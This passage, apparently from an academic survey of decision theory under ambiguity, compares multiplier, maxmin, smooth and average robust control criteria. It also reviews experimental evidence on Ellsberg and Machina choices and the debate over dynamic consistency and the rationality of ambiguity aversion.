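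A very large λ does lead to a maxmin rule, but a special one. Let u_q be the lowest utility that f can yield under q, and k_q the probability of getting it. That outcome alone contributes k_q exp(−λu_q) to the expectation in the multiplier formula, so

u_q ≤ V_q(f) ≤ u_q + (1/λ) ln(1/k_q).

As λ grows, V_q(f) approaches u_q, the worst outcome possible under model q, so the agent's value for the act approaches Σ_q π(q)u_q, the average of these worst outcomes weighted by π. This is maxmin over all the joint distributions that keep the weights π and, for each model, put no probability on outcomes that are impossible under it. If every outcome is possible under every model, as Fudenberg and Mudekereza assume, the weights stop mattering, and the rule is the one a demanding learner reaches in the long run.

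Models that exclude outcomes can produce an intermediate set. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.3 to an all-red model, 0.3 to an all-black model and 0.4 to a half-red model. In the limit, the red bet is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as is the black bet, so she behaves like a maxmin agent with the interval [0.3, 0.7]. This won't last long if she sees draws, because one ball of each colour rules out both extreme models.

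Even in the limit, average robust control cannot reproduce many maxmin rules. The limiting agent is also a Choquet agent, whose capacity for an event is the total weight of the models that give it probability one. No Choquet agent can match the maxmin agent who knows only that the first and third of three states are equally likely, so no choice of models and weights produces her preferences. By contrast, Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin over a given set of models as the extreme case of the smooth model, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

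Most cases of the smooth model are outside the variational family. With φ = ln and equal weights, for example, the model becomes the geometric-mean rule from the earlier example of a certainty independence failure. That rule lacks the shift property, which every variational agent has.

These boundaries also depend on what we call a model. If each model gives probability one to a single state, the smooth criterion becomes second-order expected utility, and if φ is also exponential, it becomes the multiplier rule. Strzalecki therefore places multiplier preferences in two traditions, one that replaces the agent's single probability and another that keeps it but lets her dislike some sources of uncertainty more than others.

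### Doubling the stakes

For a multiplier agent, multiplying every utility by k has the same effect on the value per unit as multiplying λ by k:

−(1/λ) ln E_q[exp(−λku(f))] = k × { −(1/(kλ)) ln E_q[exp(−kλu(f))] }.

The same holds for average robust control, which averages such terms, for the robust rule, which minimises them, and for the smooth criterion, with κ in place of λ. The table gives the value of the red bet divided by its prize, with λ and κ equal to 1.

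| Criterion | Prize 0.1 | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smooth ambiguity, exponential φ | 0.498 | 0.480 | 0.461 | 0.367 |
| Average robust control | 0.490 | 0.397 | 0.307 | 0.078 |
| Multiplier rule | 0.488 | 0.380 | 0.283 | 0.069 |
| Maxmin over the models | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Robust rule | 0.290 | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.036 |

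The maxmin agent is more cautious than the multiplier agent at a prize of 1 but less cautious at a prize of 2, because the multiplier value per unit drops below 0.3 at a prize of about 1.8. Under average robust control, the value per unit drops below 0.3 at a prize of about 2.1. Whether maxmin is more pessimistic than robust control therefore depends on how much is at stake.

For very large prizes, the smooth agent's value per unit approaches 0.3, the expected utility under the worse model. The value per unit approaches zero under the three rules that allow for misspecification, because agents who follow those rules come to fear losing the bet outright.

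An experimenter can vary the utility stakes without knowing the shape of u by fixing one prize and varying the chance that a winner receives it. A bet on red for a 50% chance of the prize has half the utility stakes of a bet on red for the prize itself.

### Which choices tell the criteria apart

An agent's value for one bet reveals very little about which criterion the agent uses. An agent who values the red bet at 0.380 could be a multiplier agent with λ = 1, an average robust control agent with λ ≈ 1.18, a smooth agent with κ ≈ 8.2, or a maxmin agent who puts the chance of red between 0.38 and 0.62.

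Varying the stakes of a bet helps identify which criterion an agent uses. If the value per unit of stake stays constant, the agent may be a maxmin agent or a smooth agent with φ = ln. Adding the same sure utility to every outcome distinguishes the two, because only the maxmin agent's value always rises by exactly that amount. For the smooth model, *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* relates the effect of scaling to the relative risk aversion of φ.

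Two further tests distinguish most of the remaining criteria. The first is how much the agent would pay for a bet, with a prize of 1, on which of the two urn models fits best. The second is how she chooses in Ellsberg's three-colour urn when her models are "all yellow" and "all black", weighted equally. The parameters are again 1, and the maxmin and robust agents consider every weighting of the models.

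| Criterion | Value of a bet on the model | Choices in the three-colour urn |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | 0.5 | Indifferent in both pairs |
| Smooth ambiguity, exponential φ | 0.380 | I and IV |
| Average robust control | 0.5 | II and III |
| Multiplier rule around the average model | 0.380 | Indifferent in both pairs |
| Maxmin over the models | 0 | I and IV |
| Robust rule | 0 | I and IV |

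The smooth agent values the bet on the model at 0.380 and the bet on red at 0.480. Average robust control reverses that order, valuing the bet on the model at 0.5 and the bet on red at 0.397. An agent's ranking of the two bets therefore shows whether she doubts her weights or her models. Maxmin and the robust rule give the same answers to both questions in the table, but only the robust agent's value per unit falls as the prize grows.

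For an agent with an entropy cost, the natural test is still to split a prize.

*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022), which Lanzani cites as a way to avoid bets on models, axiomatises the smooth criterion using only preferences over ordinary acts. In an urn, the long-run share of red then stands in for the model. But *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* points out that this approach does not sharply separate doubts about the prior from doubts about the models. If the two models are 30% and 70% red, an agent who fears misspecification may expect a long-run share of 40%. She may therefore refuse a bet that the share will be 30% or 70%, which the smooth agent would regard as certain to pay.

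## Do people choose as these axioms require?

The richest test of these theories uses portfolio choices instead of urn bets. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment that David Ahn and co-authors published in 2014, in which 154 people each made 50 choices. In each round, they divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out, at prices that changed from round to round. They knew that one particular account had a ⅓ chance of paying, but not how the remaining ⅔ was split between the other two. Another 168 people made the same kind of choices knowing that each account had a ⅓ chance.

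This experiment is a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. A subject who dislikes ambiguity can put equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, so that the unknown split no longer affects her payoff. One subject did almost exactly that in nearly every round, whatever the prices.

Almost nobody fits any theory perfectly over 50 choices, so Dembo and colleagues gave each subject a score for each theory. A score of 0.9 means the subject's choices fit the theory if we allow her to waste up to a tenth of each budget. In computing the scores, they assumed nothing about the shape of u except that it is increasing and continuous.

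| Theory | Score above 0.85 | Score above 0.9 | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with each account at ⅓ | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Any rule that respects dominance, with each account at ⅓ | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| α-maxmin | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Any rule that respects dominance given only the known odds | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The last row also requires the rule to treat the two uncertain accounts alike. It covers the symmetric forms of maxmin, α-maxmin and the smooth model, so its lead over the second row is the most that ambiguity could explain. Greater flexibility does not fully explain this lead, which was larger for real subjects than for simulated subjects who obeyed the second row's theory up to random error.

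Most of the ambiguity aversion was mild. The best-fitting α was below 0.65 for nearly everyone. The median was just above ½, and at ½ α-maxmin is the same as expected utility in this setting. An agent with α = 0.55 chooses like a maxmin agent who lets each uncertain account's probability range from 0.30 to 0.37. α-maxmin fit better for 42.9% of subjects, and a rule that uses a single probability, but need not be expected utility, fit better for 44.8%.

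### How random payment hides ambiguity aversion

Suppose an experimenter asks a subject to choose between a known and an unknown bag for a bet on red, and then again for a bet on blue. A coin toss decides which choice counts. If she picks the unknown bag both times, she wins with probability ½ whatever colour comes out, because the coin is equally likely to have selected either bet. Ellsberg did not want his subjects to create this mixture. An ambiguity-averse subject who notices it will look neutral to ambiguity.

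Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, measured how much this matters. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and the unknown bag held two chips of undisclosed colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so a subject had to give up money to avoid ambiguity. In the control group, 84 people picked a colour and made one choice, and 50% took the known bag. Another 350 people made two or six choices, with one selected at random for payment, and 25% to 29% of them took the known bag for both colours.

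Random guessing would also give 50% and 25%, but other results rule it out. Subjects who made two choices picked the unknown bag twice much more often than guessing predicts, and those who made six were far more consistent than guessers would be. The 50% may even be too low, because someone who took the unknown bag might value avoiding ambiguity at less than 20 cents, or might think one colour more likely.

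One proposed remedy is to select the question for payment before subjects choose. A subject who values each bet first and then considers the random selection would have no hedge. But the share was 28.7% with early selection and 25.3% with late selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subjects who hedged seemed not to care about the order, as Anscombe and Aumann's reversal-of-order condition requires. In a follow-up with 215 people, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after selecting the question. Random payment then lowered the share by about 11 percentage points, a weakly significant effect.

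The portfolio experiment also paid subjects for one randomly chosen round. Hedging was harder there, because they faced 50 different budgets one at a time and could not see the later ones.

### When people seek ambiguity

People avoid unknown odds in some bets and seek them in others. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) describes a common finding that people seek uncertainty when a win is unlikely and avoid it when a win is moderately or very likely. Aurélien Baillon and Han Bleichrodt reported in 2015 that this pattern reverses for losses, with people avoiding ambiguity when a loss is unlikely and seeking it when a loss is likely. Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found in a large representative sample that people respond too weakly to differences in likelihood, which also makes unlikely ambiguous wins attractive.

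These reversals conflict with uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn contains balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and an agent finds a bet on any one colour as good as a bet on any other. An equal mixture of all ten bets wins with a known 10% chance. Uncertainty aversion implies that the mixture is at least as good as each bet, so she cannot prefer an unknown small chance to a known one. The same argument applies to bets that lose money.

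α-maxmin can handle the small chances. With α = 0.6 and a probability between 0 and 0.3 for each colour, a bet on one colour is worth 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, more than a known chance of 0.1. It does not handle the likely losses with the same α. If the chance of losing 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent values the bet at −0.54, which is worse than a known even chance.

### Machina's reflection example

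In 2009 Mark Machina proposed choices that are hard to reconcile even with theories built to explain Ellsberg's bets. Blavatskyy gives a four-colour version in *Modeling Ambiguity Aversion as Aversion to Utility Dispersion Caused by Ambiguous Events*. Half the balls in an urn are red or blue and half are yellow or green, but nobody knows how either half is divided between its two colours. Payoffs are in dollars.

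| Act | Red | Blue | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| g | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| h | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| l | 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Reading f from right to left gives l, and reading g the same way gives h. Someone with no reason to favour any colour should therefore find f as good as l and g as good as h. If she prefers f to g, she should also prefer l to h.

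An agent who follows Schmeidler's Choquet rule cannot do this. For her, f and g differ only in whether the top prize falls on yellow or blue, so she prefers f exactly when yellow has the larger capacity. The same comparison decides between h and l, so if she prefers f to g, she must prefer h to l. L'Haridon and Placido (2010), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, found that over 70% of subjects broke this rule, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The typical choices were f and l.

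Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011), in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes*, showed that Machina's examples also contradict maxmin, variational preferences, α-maxmin and the smooth model. For the criteria that satisfy uncertainty aversion, a short calculation shows why. Set u(0) = 0 and w = u(4,000)/u(8,000), and let x and y be the probabilities of red and yellow. If the agent trusts the even split between the two halves, the expected utilities are

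E[f] = ½u(4,000) + y u(8,000),

E[l] = ½u(4,000) + (½ − x) u(8,000),

E[g] = (x + y) u(4,000) + (½ − x) u(8,000) = wE[f] + (1−w)E[l].

So g has the same expected utility as a mixture of f and l, whatever the unknown proportions are. Since f ~ l, uncertainty aversion implies that the mixture is at least as good as f. The agent therefore cannot strictly prefer f to g.

In the models, g is the better hedge because its expected utility depends on two unknown splits, which may offset each other, while that of f depends only on how yellow and green divide. Suppose 8,000 dollars has utility 1, 4,000 has utility ½, and each half of the urn is entirely one colour, with all four combinations equally likely. A smooth agent with φ(x) = −exp(−x) then values f at 0.469 and g at 0.484. People who choose f seem to care less about hedging than about getting 4,000 dollars from half the urn with no ambiguity.

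An agent who uses average robust control can make the typical choices if she also doubts the even split. If her structured models are the same four compositions and λ = 1, she values f at 0.469 and g at 0.455. She prefers f because its value varies more between models, and she does not mind that variation. For the same reason, she makes the unpopular choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Blavatskyy reports a similar problem for α-maxmin, which can fit Ellsberg's example or Machina's, but not both with the same parameters.

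Theorists have proposed several solutions. Blavatskyy's model, which adjusts expected utility for differences in utility between states with unknown probabilities, can accommodate both examples. Joffily and van de Laar (2025), in *A Bayesian approach to the Machina paradox*, instead attribute the choices in both to pessimistic prior beliefs about outcomes people have not observed. Their model predicts stronger ambiguity aversion in the reflection example when the middle prize is closer to the worst one, which experimenters could test by varying the middle prize.

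### Do people dislike ambiguity or two-stage lotteries?

Each criterion in the variational family implies that an agent reduces compound lotteries. If chance picks an urn and then a ball, and the agent knows the odds at both stages, she cares only about the overall probability of winning. Yoram Halevy tested this in 2007 by asking people to value bets on four urns. One had known contents, one had unknown contents, and chance determined the contents of the other two. Halevy found a close link between disliking ambiguity and failing to reduce compound lotteries, though no single model described everyone's choices.

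This link suggests that some apparent ambiguity aversion is really a dislike of uncertainty that comes in stages. Later studies have replicated it with varying success. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, used simple probabilities and found that most of their subjects, students and policy makers, reduced lotteries with known odds, but that most were still not neutral towards ambiguity.

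Aydogan and colleagues used decks of cards to separate the possible motives. They asked 125 students in Italy to compare sure amounts with bets that paid €20 if a card had the colour they chose. The table shows how much less, in euros, the average student would accept for each bet than for a bet on a deck that was half black and half red.

| What the student knew about the deck | 0% or 100% black | 25% or 75% black |
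|---|---|---|
| The two compositions were equally likely | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| It had one of the two, with unknown odds | 1.18 | 1.81 |
| It probably had one of the two, but might have another | 1.71 | 2.10 |

The figure was 2.30 for a deck the students knew nothing about. On average, they gave up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid not knowing the odds of the two compositions, and a further 5.3% to avoid the chance that neither was right. They also disliked two-stage lotteries, but only when the second stage involved chance, as in the 25% or 75% column.

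About 20% of the students fitted expected utility. Another 31% reduced compound lotteries but reacted to ambiguity or misspecification, and 41% reacted to ambiguity or misspecification and also failed to reduce compound lotteries. Only 8% fitted the theory that people dislike two-stage lotteries and treat ambiguity as another two-stage lottery.

The same reactions to ambiguity and misspecification appeared among 84 actuaries with prizes of €200 and among 740 online participants who each saw only one type of two-composition deck. Neither group showed a significant average dislike of compound lotteries, so mathematical skill may remove that dislike without removing ambiguity aversion.

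The experimenters selected in advance which question would be paid. Baillon, Halevy and Li's findings on early selection suggest that some subjects may still have hedged, so the true premiums may be larger.

The first column is a direct problem for average robust control, whose agent is neutral about which model is right. A bet on a deck that is all black or all red is a bet on which model is right, but the students valued it €1.11 less than the equally likely version. Maxmin can match this figure if utility is linear and the weight on each composition ranges from about 44% to 56%. Maxmin over the two models themselves would make the bet worthless.

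The second column helps compare maxmin with the smooth model. Moving the compositions from 0% and 100% to 25% and 75% halves the difference between them. Maxmin over the same range of weights predicts that the premium for unknown odds also halves, from €1.11 to about €0.56. The smooth model with an exponential φ predicts that it falls to about a quarter, or €0.28. The actual average was €0.50, closer to maxmin's prediction, although sampling error could explain much of the gap.

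The premium for misspecification is harder to interpret. When a deck might have some other composition, a student can add more compositions to her list and be unsure how to weigh them. She then faces ambiguity over a longer list, and need not distrust every model on it. Relative entropy also fits badly here, because it leaves no room for an agent to fear misspecification around an all-black or all-red model, yet the students gave up another €0.50 in that column.

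### The evidence on each axiom

Most people violate weak order, but only slightly. In the portfolio experiment, only 20 of the 154 subjects made choices that some complete and transitive ranking could explain exactly. The median subject contradicted herself in four pairs of choices, but allowing her to waste 3.6% of each budget removed every inconsistency. The figures were similar when people knew all the odds, so these failures don't favour one theory of ambiguity over another. Only one subject respected dominance exactly, even when Dembo and colleagues assumed nothing about how the two uncertain accounts split their combined probability of ⅔.

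The sure-thing principle describes choices less well when odds are unknown. If the states are the three accounts, a multiplier agent chooses like an expected-utility maximiser, so the first row of the portfolio table applies to her too, and only 28.6% of subjects score above 0.9. The multiplier model can fit better only if the agent treats the unknown split as a separate source of uncertainty. With a symmetric belief over models of the unknown split, average robust control ranks portfolios as a smooth agent with a *convex* φ would. It therefore predicts mild ambiguity seeking, but most subjects who departed from neutrality leaned towards ambiguity aversion.

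Uncertainty aversion describes many choices between even bets, but it conflicts with the typical choices in Machina's example and with ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses. Nakamura and Yanagita's alternative, weak uncertainty aversion, is consistent with the evidence on small chances because it allows the α-maxmin rule used above.

There is less evidence on certainty independence. The earlier direct test found violations of both the full and the weak axiom. Berger and Bosetti found that absolute ambiguity aversion decreases while relative ambiguity aversion stays constant. If they measure both in units of utility, as the axioms require, decreasing absolute aversion contradicts weak certainty independence and therefore all variational models. A smooth model with a logarithmic or power φ would fit both findings.

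None of these experiments was designed to test average robust control, and its axioms about bets on models have been tested only indirectly, with the all-black or all-red decks. Testing Lanzani's account of how λ changes with evidence would take a different experiment, in which subjects watch their models fail and then value new bets. The direct evidence on entropy-modified expected utility comes from splitting prizes under known odds. A test of Fudenberg and Mudekereza's joint criterion would have to vary how evenly a fixed chance of loss is spread across scenarios, while keeping the subjects' doubts about their models the same.

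## Is it rational to violate the sure-thing principle in these ways?

Experiments can show that people violate the sure-thing principle, but not whether it is irrational to do so. The main argument that it is irrational is that, when choices are made in stages, an agent who violates the principle can form a plan, receive some news and then want to drop the plan.

### A plan the agent wants to abandon

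Ellsberg's three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose an experimenter draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 1 unit of utility. If it isn't, she bets on red or on black, and gets 1 unit if she is correct. A plan to bet on red amounts to bet III (red or yellow), and a plan to bet on black amounts to bet IV (black or yellow).

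Suppose the agent follows maxmin, and her priors give red a probability of ⅓ and black a probability between ⅙ and ½. Before the announcement, bet IV is worth ⅔ and bet III is worth ½, so she plans to bet on black. She then hears that the ball is not yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' rule. Red's probability now lies between 0.4 and 0.667, and black's between 0.333 and 0.6. The bet on red is worth 0.4 and the bet on black is worth 0.333, so she wants to switch to red.

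She preferred black because black and yellow together had known odds. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, that advantage is gone. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red (⅓ against ⅙) and kept to the plan.

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot satisfy both *consequentialism*, which requires her to ignore payoffs in states she has ruled out, and *dynamic consistency*, which requires her to carry out the plan she thought best. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, her options are the same whether or not yellow would have paid, so consequentialism requires the same bet in both cases. Dynamic consistency then requires her to plan the same bet in both cases. This is the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's preferences violate.

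### Paying to avoid free information

An agent who doesn't foresee her change of mind can end up with less in every state. Suppose she can take bet III directly or pay 0.05 to enter the two-stage problem. She pays, because she plans to bet on black and values that plan at 0.617. After learning that the ball is not yellow, she switches to red. Whatever the colour of the ball, she ends up with 0.05 less than if she had taken bet III directly.

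An agent who does foresee it avoids this trap but may refuse information. If she has to choose a colour before the announcement, she picks black and holds bet IV, worth ⅔. If she chooses afterwards, she knows she will pick red and so hold bet III, worth ½. She would therefore give up as much as ⅙ in utility to avoid a free announcement. An expected-utility maximiser would never give up any utility to avoid one.

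### Should she be embarrassed?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use examples like these to argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it after someone has analysed it for her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices pass this test only if nobody points out what they imply over time.

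Another of their examples concerns an agent who does keep to her plans. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless she first spends S, which raises its payoff to 1. If S is below ⅓, she spends it and later bets on black. If S is above ⅓, she keeps it and later bets on red. By the time she bets, she knows that the ball isn't yellow and can't recover S, yet her bet depends on whether she spent it.

They also object to calling a set of priors "beliefs". In their view, beliefs should change only in response to facts, and choices based on them should agree with earlier plans. A single prior updated by Bayes' rule meets both conditions. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit: in ordinary life the person offering a bet can often rig the odds, so people learn to be wary, and they stay wary in laboratories where nobody can rig them.

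Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency cannot all hold together, but any two can, and that which one to give up is a matter of the theorist's taste. In the sunk-cost example, S only determines which plan is best. The later bets would differ in the same way if S were zero and we compared the case where yellow pays with the case where it doesn't.

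Siniscalchi argues that the agent is giving up information in exchange for commitment. If she could bind herself to a plan, news could never hurt her, since she could always plan to ignore it. A variation on the example separates the value of information from the value of commitment. Suppose that without the announcement she can choose only bet III or a bet on black alone. With it, she can bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on either other colour when it isn't. If she could commit, she could use the announcement to make bet IV, raising her value from ½ to ⅔. Without commitment she will end up with bet III anyway, so the announcement is worth nothing to her.

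Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argued that a smoker who flushes away her cigarettes is guarding against a craving that reasoning can't remove, whereas an agent constructs her own way of handling uncertainty and can change it if she dislikes the results. Siniscalchi answers by assuming that she has already had every chance to revise her preferences. If she still has them, he argues, a critic who calls them embarrassing is only reporting the critic's own preferences.

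This answer depends on whether people would keep such preferences. Ellsberg's respondents reconsidered their choices in single-stage bets, and someone who stands by those choices may still change her mind when she learns that she would pay to stay ignorant. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that people would be embarrassed without testing whether they are. Siniscalchi also doubts that misapplied habits can explain so many experimental results, and calls for evidence on how people behave when decisions come in stages.

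*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* also replies that many of the critique's arguments do not apply to several newer models of ambiguity, and that urns are a poor setting for judging why a reasonable person might be cautious.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions the way critics apply dynamic consistency. A plan covers the contingencies that the agent expects, which may differ from those in the theorist's diagram. Suppose she thinks the experimenter may announce whether the ball is yellow or may say nothing. She would bet on red after "not yellow" and on black after silence. Her initial preference for black then matches what she would do after silence, so she has not contradicted herself. Hill also shows that such an agent turns down information only when it would compromise other information she expected to receive.

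Hill's defence is weaker when the experimenter describes the procedure fully and the agent believes the description. Hill proves that the agent's set of priors must then have a special form, and a set of that form does not produce Ellsberg's choices in this problem.

### Rectangular sets of priors

That special form is called rectangularity. Epstein and Schneider (2002) proved in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent at every stage of a given flow of information exactly when her set of priors is rectangular and she updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by taking the probabilities of the possible announcements from one prior in the set and the probabilities that follow each announcement from any prior in the set, which can differ from one announcement to the next.

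The set used above fails the test. Under the prior with the most black balls, "not yellow" has probability ⅚. Under the prior with the fewest, red has probability ⅔ given "not yellow". Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 0.556, but red has probability ⅓ under every prior in the set. The table compares the original set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

| Bet | Original set | Rectangular set |
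|---|---|---|
| I: red | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| II: black | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| III: red or yellow | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| IV: black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.444 |

The agent now prefers III to IV, plans to bet on red and does so. She is consistent, but she no longer makes one of Ellsberg's two choices. She also acts as if red's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.556, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

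Epstein and Schneider point out this reversal themselves and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They distinguish the probabilities an agent thinks possible from the set representing her preferences, which also reflects her reasoning about later choices. Rectangular sets are more natural when uncertainty unfolds step by step. For example, a price may rise or fall by 1 each period, and the agent may think the chance of a rise lies in the same interval whatever happened before.

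Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what information the agent will receive. If the experimenter announced whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should tell the agent what to do with whatever information she gets. This is a fair objection to treating rectangularity as a general requirement of rationality. It matters less to an economist who knows what information arrives in a market and wants a tractable model of how investors respond.

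### Updating that depends on the plan

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep both Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of her priors, and this subset depends on her plan and on the options she had.

If yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on black. After "not yellow" she drops every prior under which black is less likely than red, which leaves black's probability between 0.5 and 0.6. If yellow pays nothing, she plans to bet on red and drops the priors under which black is more likely, which leaves black's probability between 0.333 and 0.5. (She has to be this strict because she could also toss a coin to choose a colour, and that would win with probability ½.)

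These two sets share the value 0.5, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that a third option can prevent her from using it in both cases. Suppose that, if the ball isn't yellow, she can also take a sure 0.55. This changes neither plan. But to keep to her plans, she now needs black's probability to be at least 0.55 when yellow pays and at most 0.45 when it doesn't, so she must interpret the same announcement in incompatible ways.

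Hanany and Klibanoff see this as the natural result of preferences in which the value of a payoff on black depends on the payoff on yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that an agent who learns that the ball isn't yellow also learns that the payoff on yellow no longer matters. Siniscalchi, who defends ambiguity aversion, shares their misgivings. Suppose the agent also knows that at most 30 balls are black, and that yellow pays 1. Betting on red and betting on black are then equally good plans. If she chooses black, she has to discard every prior except the one that gives each colour ⅓, so she sees no ambiguity after the announcement. If yellow pays nothing, she keeps all her priors and does see ambiguity. But ambiguity is supposed to depend on her information, which is the same in both cases.

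This objection is stronger than the complaint about sunk costs. An agent can sensibly keep a promise to herself after the reason for it has gone, but that gives her a reason to stick to the bet, not to change her view of what is in the urn. Under sophisticated planning, she foresees her later choice and takes it as given. This doesn't change her beliefs, but it means she sometimes pays to avoid information.

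### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Howard Raiffa used a coin flip to argue against Ellsberg's choices. The maxmin agent values a bet on either colour at 0.3 because her models are 30% and 70% red. Instead of paying to switch to a half-red urn, she can flip a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. This gives her a ½ chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

Raiffa further argues that an agent who is indifferent between betting on either colour shouldn't care whether a coin picks the colour, so she should value each bet as much as the toss. This step again uses the independence axiom, which an agent who values hedging rejects.

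Even the first step depends on timing, as *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Monet and Vergopoulos, 2023) explains. If the ball's colour is settled before the coin lands, the agent faces a fair toss whatever the colour, so the arrangement is worth 0.5. If the coin lands first, she holds a bet on red after heads or a bet on black after tails, each worth 0.3. If she works backwards from these values, the arrangement is worth only 0.3, and the coin has removed no ambiguity.

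The bet wins on heads and red or on tails and black. It can be described as a coin toss between two bets on the urn, which suggests that the coin reduces ambiguity, or as a draw from the urn that decides between two bets on the coin, which suggests that the urn adds ambiguity to bets with known odds. The usual version of the Anscombe–Aumann framework assumes that the state is settled before the lottery, so it allows only the first description. Monet and Vergopoulos give axioms for the reverse order, using a capacity for the urn and an ordinary probability for the coin. They find both orders plausible but prefer the reverse order for modelling ambiguity aversion because it allows stronger aversion.

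When the coin is tossed first, the same conflict arises as in the two-stage urn. Before the toss, every prior gives the agent a winning chance of ½, so she values the arrangement at 0.5. After heads, she would like to swap her bet on red for a bet with known odds. Making her priors rectangular would remove the conflict, but only by allowing red to have probability 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, as if the urn's composition depended on the toss. That makes sense if someone fills the urn after seeing the toss. Otherwise the composition is fixed, and she does better to commit in advance to the bet the coin selects. Raiffa's coin therefore protects an agent who can commit, whether it is tossed before or after the draw.

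### The case for caution

The positive case for these criteria is that the evidence may not justify any single prior. Machina and Siniscalchi trace the idea to Keynes, who held that some probabilities cannot be compared. Someone setting out for a walk may be unable to say that rain is more likely than not, less likely, or equally likely. Similarly, an agent facing the three-colour urn has no evidence that 30 balls are black rather than 36. She could choose 30 by symmetry, but that symmetry comes from her ignorance, not from information about the urn.

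In their draft *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. They argue that caution about the "true" probabilities makes sense when someone else is better informed and may exploit the agent, and that game theory already covers such cases. But an agent, like Keynes's walker, can lack grounds for a precise probability even when there is no opponent.

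If her evidence leaves two options unranked, she still has to choose, and she can choose cautiously, as in the 2010 account with two preference relations. This account also clarifies what goes wrong in the two-stage urn. Whether red or black is the better bet depends on whether there are fewer or more than 30 black balls. Her priors differ on that both before and after she learns "not yellow". She therefore can't justify ranking either bet above the other at either stage, and only her cautious choice reverses.

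By the same standard, an agent can defend paying up to ⅙ to avoid the announcement. She ends up with bet IV minus the payment instead of bet III, and for any payment below ⅙ that exchange is better under at least one of her priors. Failing to foresee her switch is indefensible, because it can leave her with bet III minus 0.05, which is worse under every prior than the bet III she could have had. Caution about unranked options is therefore defensible if the agent looks ahead, and she should expect to find commitment valuable.

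### How far do the objections reach average robust control?

Under Lanzani's axiom of Dynamic Consistency over Models, an agent using average robust control updates the weights π by Bayes' rule, so the complaint that ambiguity-averse agents have nothing recognisable as beliefs does not apply to these weights.

She can still abandon plans, because she need not obey the sure-thing principle when acts depend on both the model and the outcome. In the earlier three-colour urn example, with equally weighted all-yellow and all-black models and λ = 1, learning that the ball is not yellow raises the weight on the all-black model from ½ to ¾ by Bayes' rule. The ball is then certain to be red under the all-yellow model and has a ⅓ probability of being red under the all-black model. Suppose she updates each model in this way and leaves λ unchanged.

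| Colour she bets on | Before, if yellow pays nothing | Before, if yellow pays 1 | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.237 | 0.618 | 0.427 |
| Black | 0.274 | 0.547 | 0.410 |

If yellow pays nothing, the average robust control agent plans to bet on black but switches to red after the announcement. She would give up as much as 0.037 to choose before it. The maxmin agent, by contrast, switched only when yellow paid. An agent who uses average robust control can therefore also be averse to information, even with λ fixed. Her plan and her later choice agree if she has only one model, because she is then a multiplier agent and obeys the sure-thing principle, or if the announcement tells her exactly which model fits best.

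Raiffa's coin works much as it does for maxmin. On the urn with models of 30% and 70% red, the arrangement is worth 0.5 if the coin lands last and she trusts it, and 0.397 if it lands first and she works backwards. If she distrusts the coin as much as the urn, so that each model includes it, the arrangement is worth 0.380, less than a plain bet on red. Randomising helps her only if she trusts the coin more than the urn.

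The positive case gives average robust control only partial support. Average robust control requires exact weights on models, and someone who cannot justify one probability for black will often find it just as hard to justify one set of weights. Caution about unranked options leads to the robust rule rather than an average. Simple models are rarely exactly right, which does support guarding against errors within each model. But an agent who also averages across models needs a separate reason to trust her weights, such as a long record of data showing how well each model fits.
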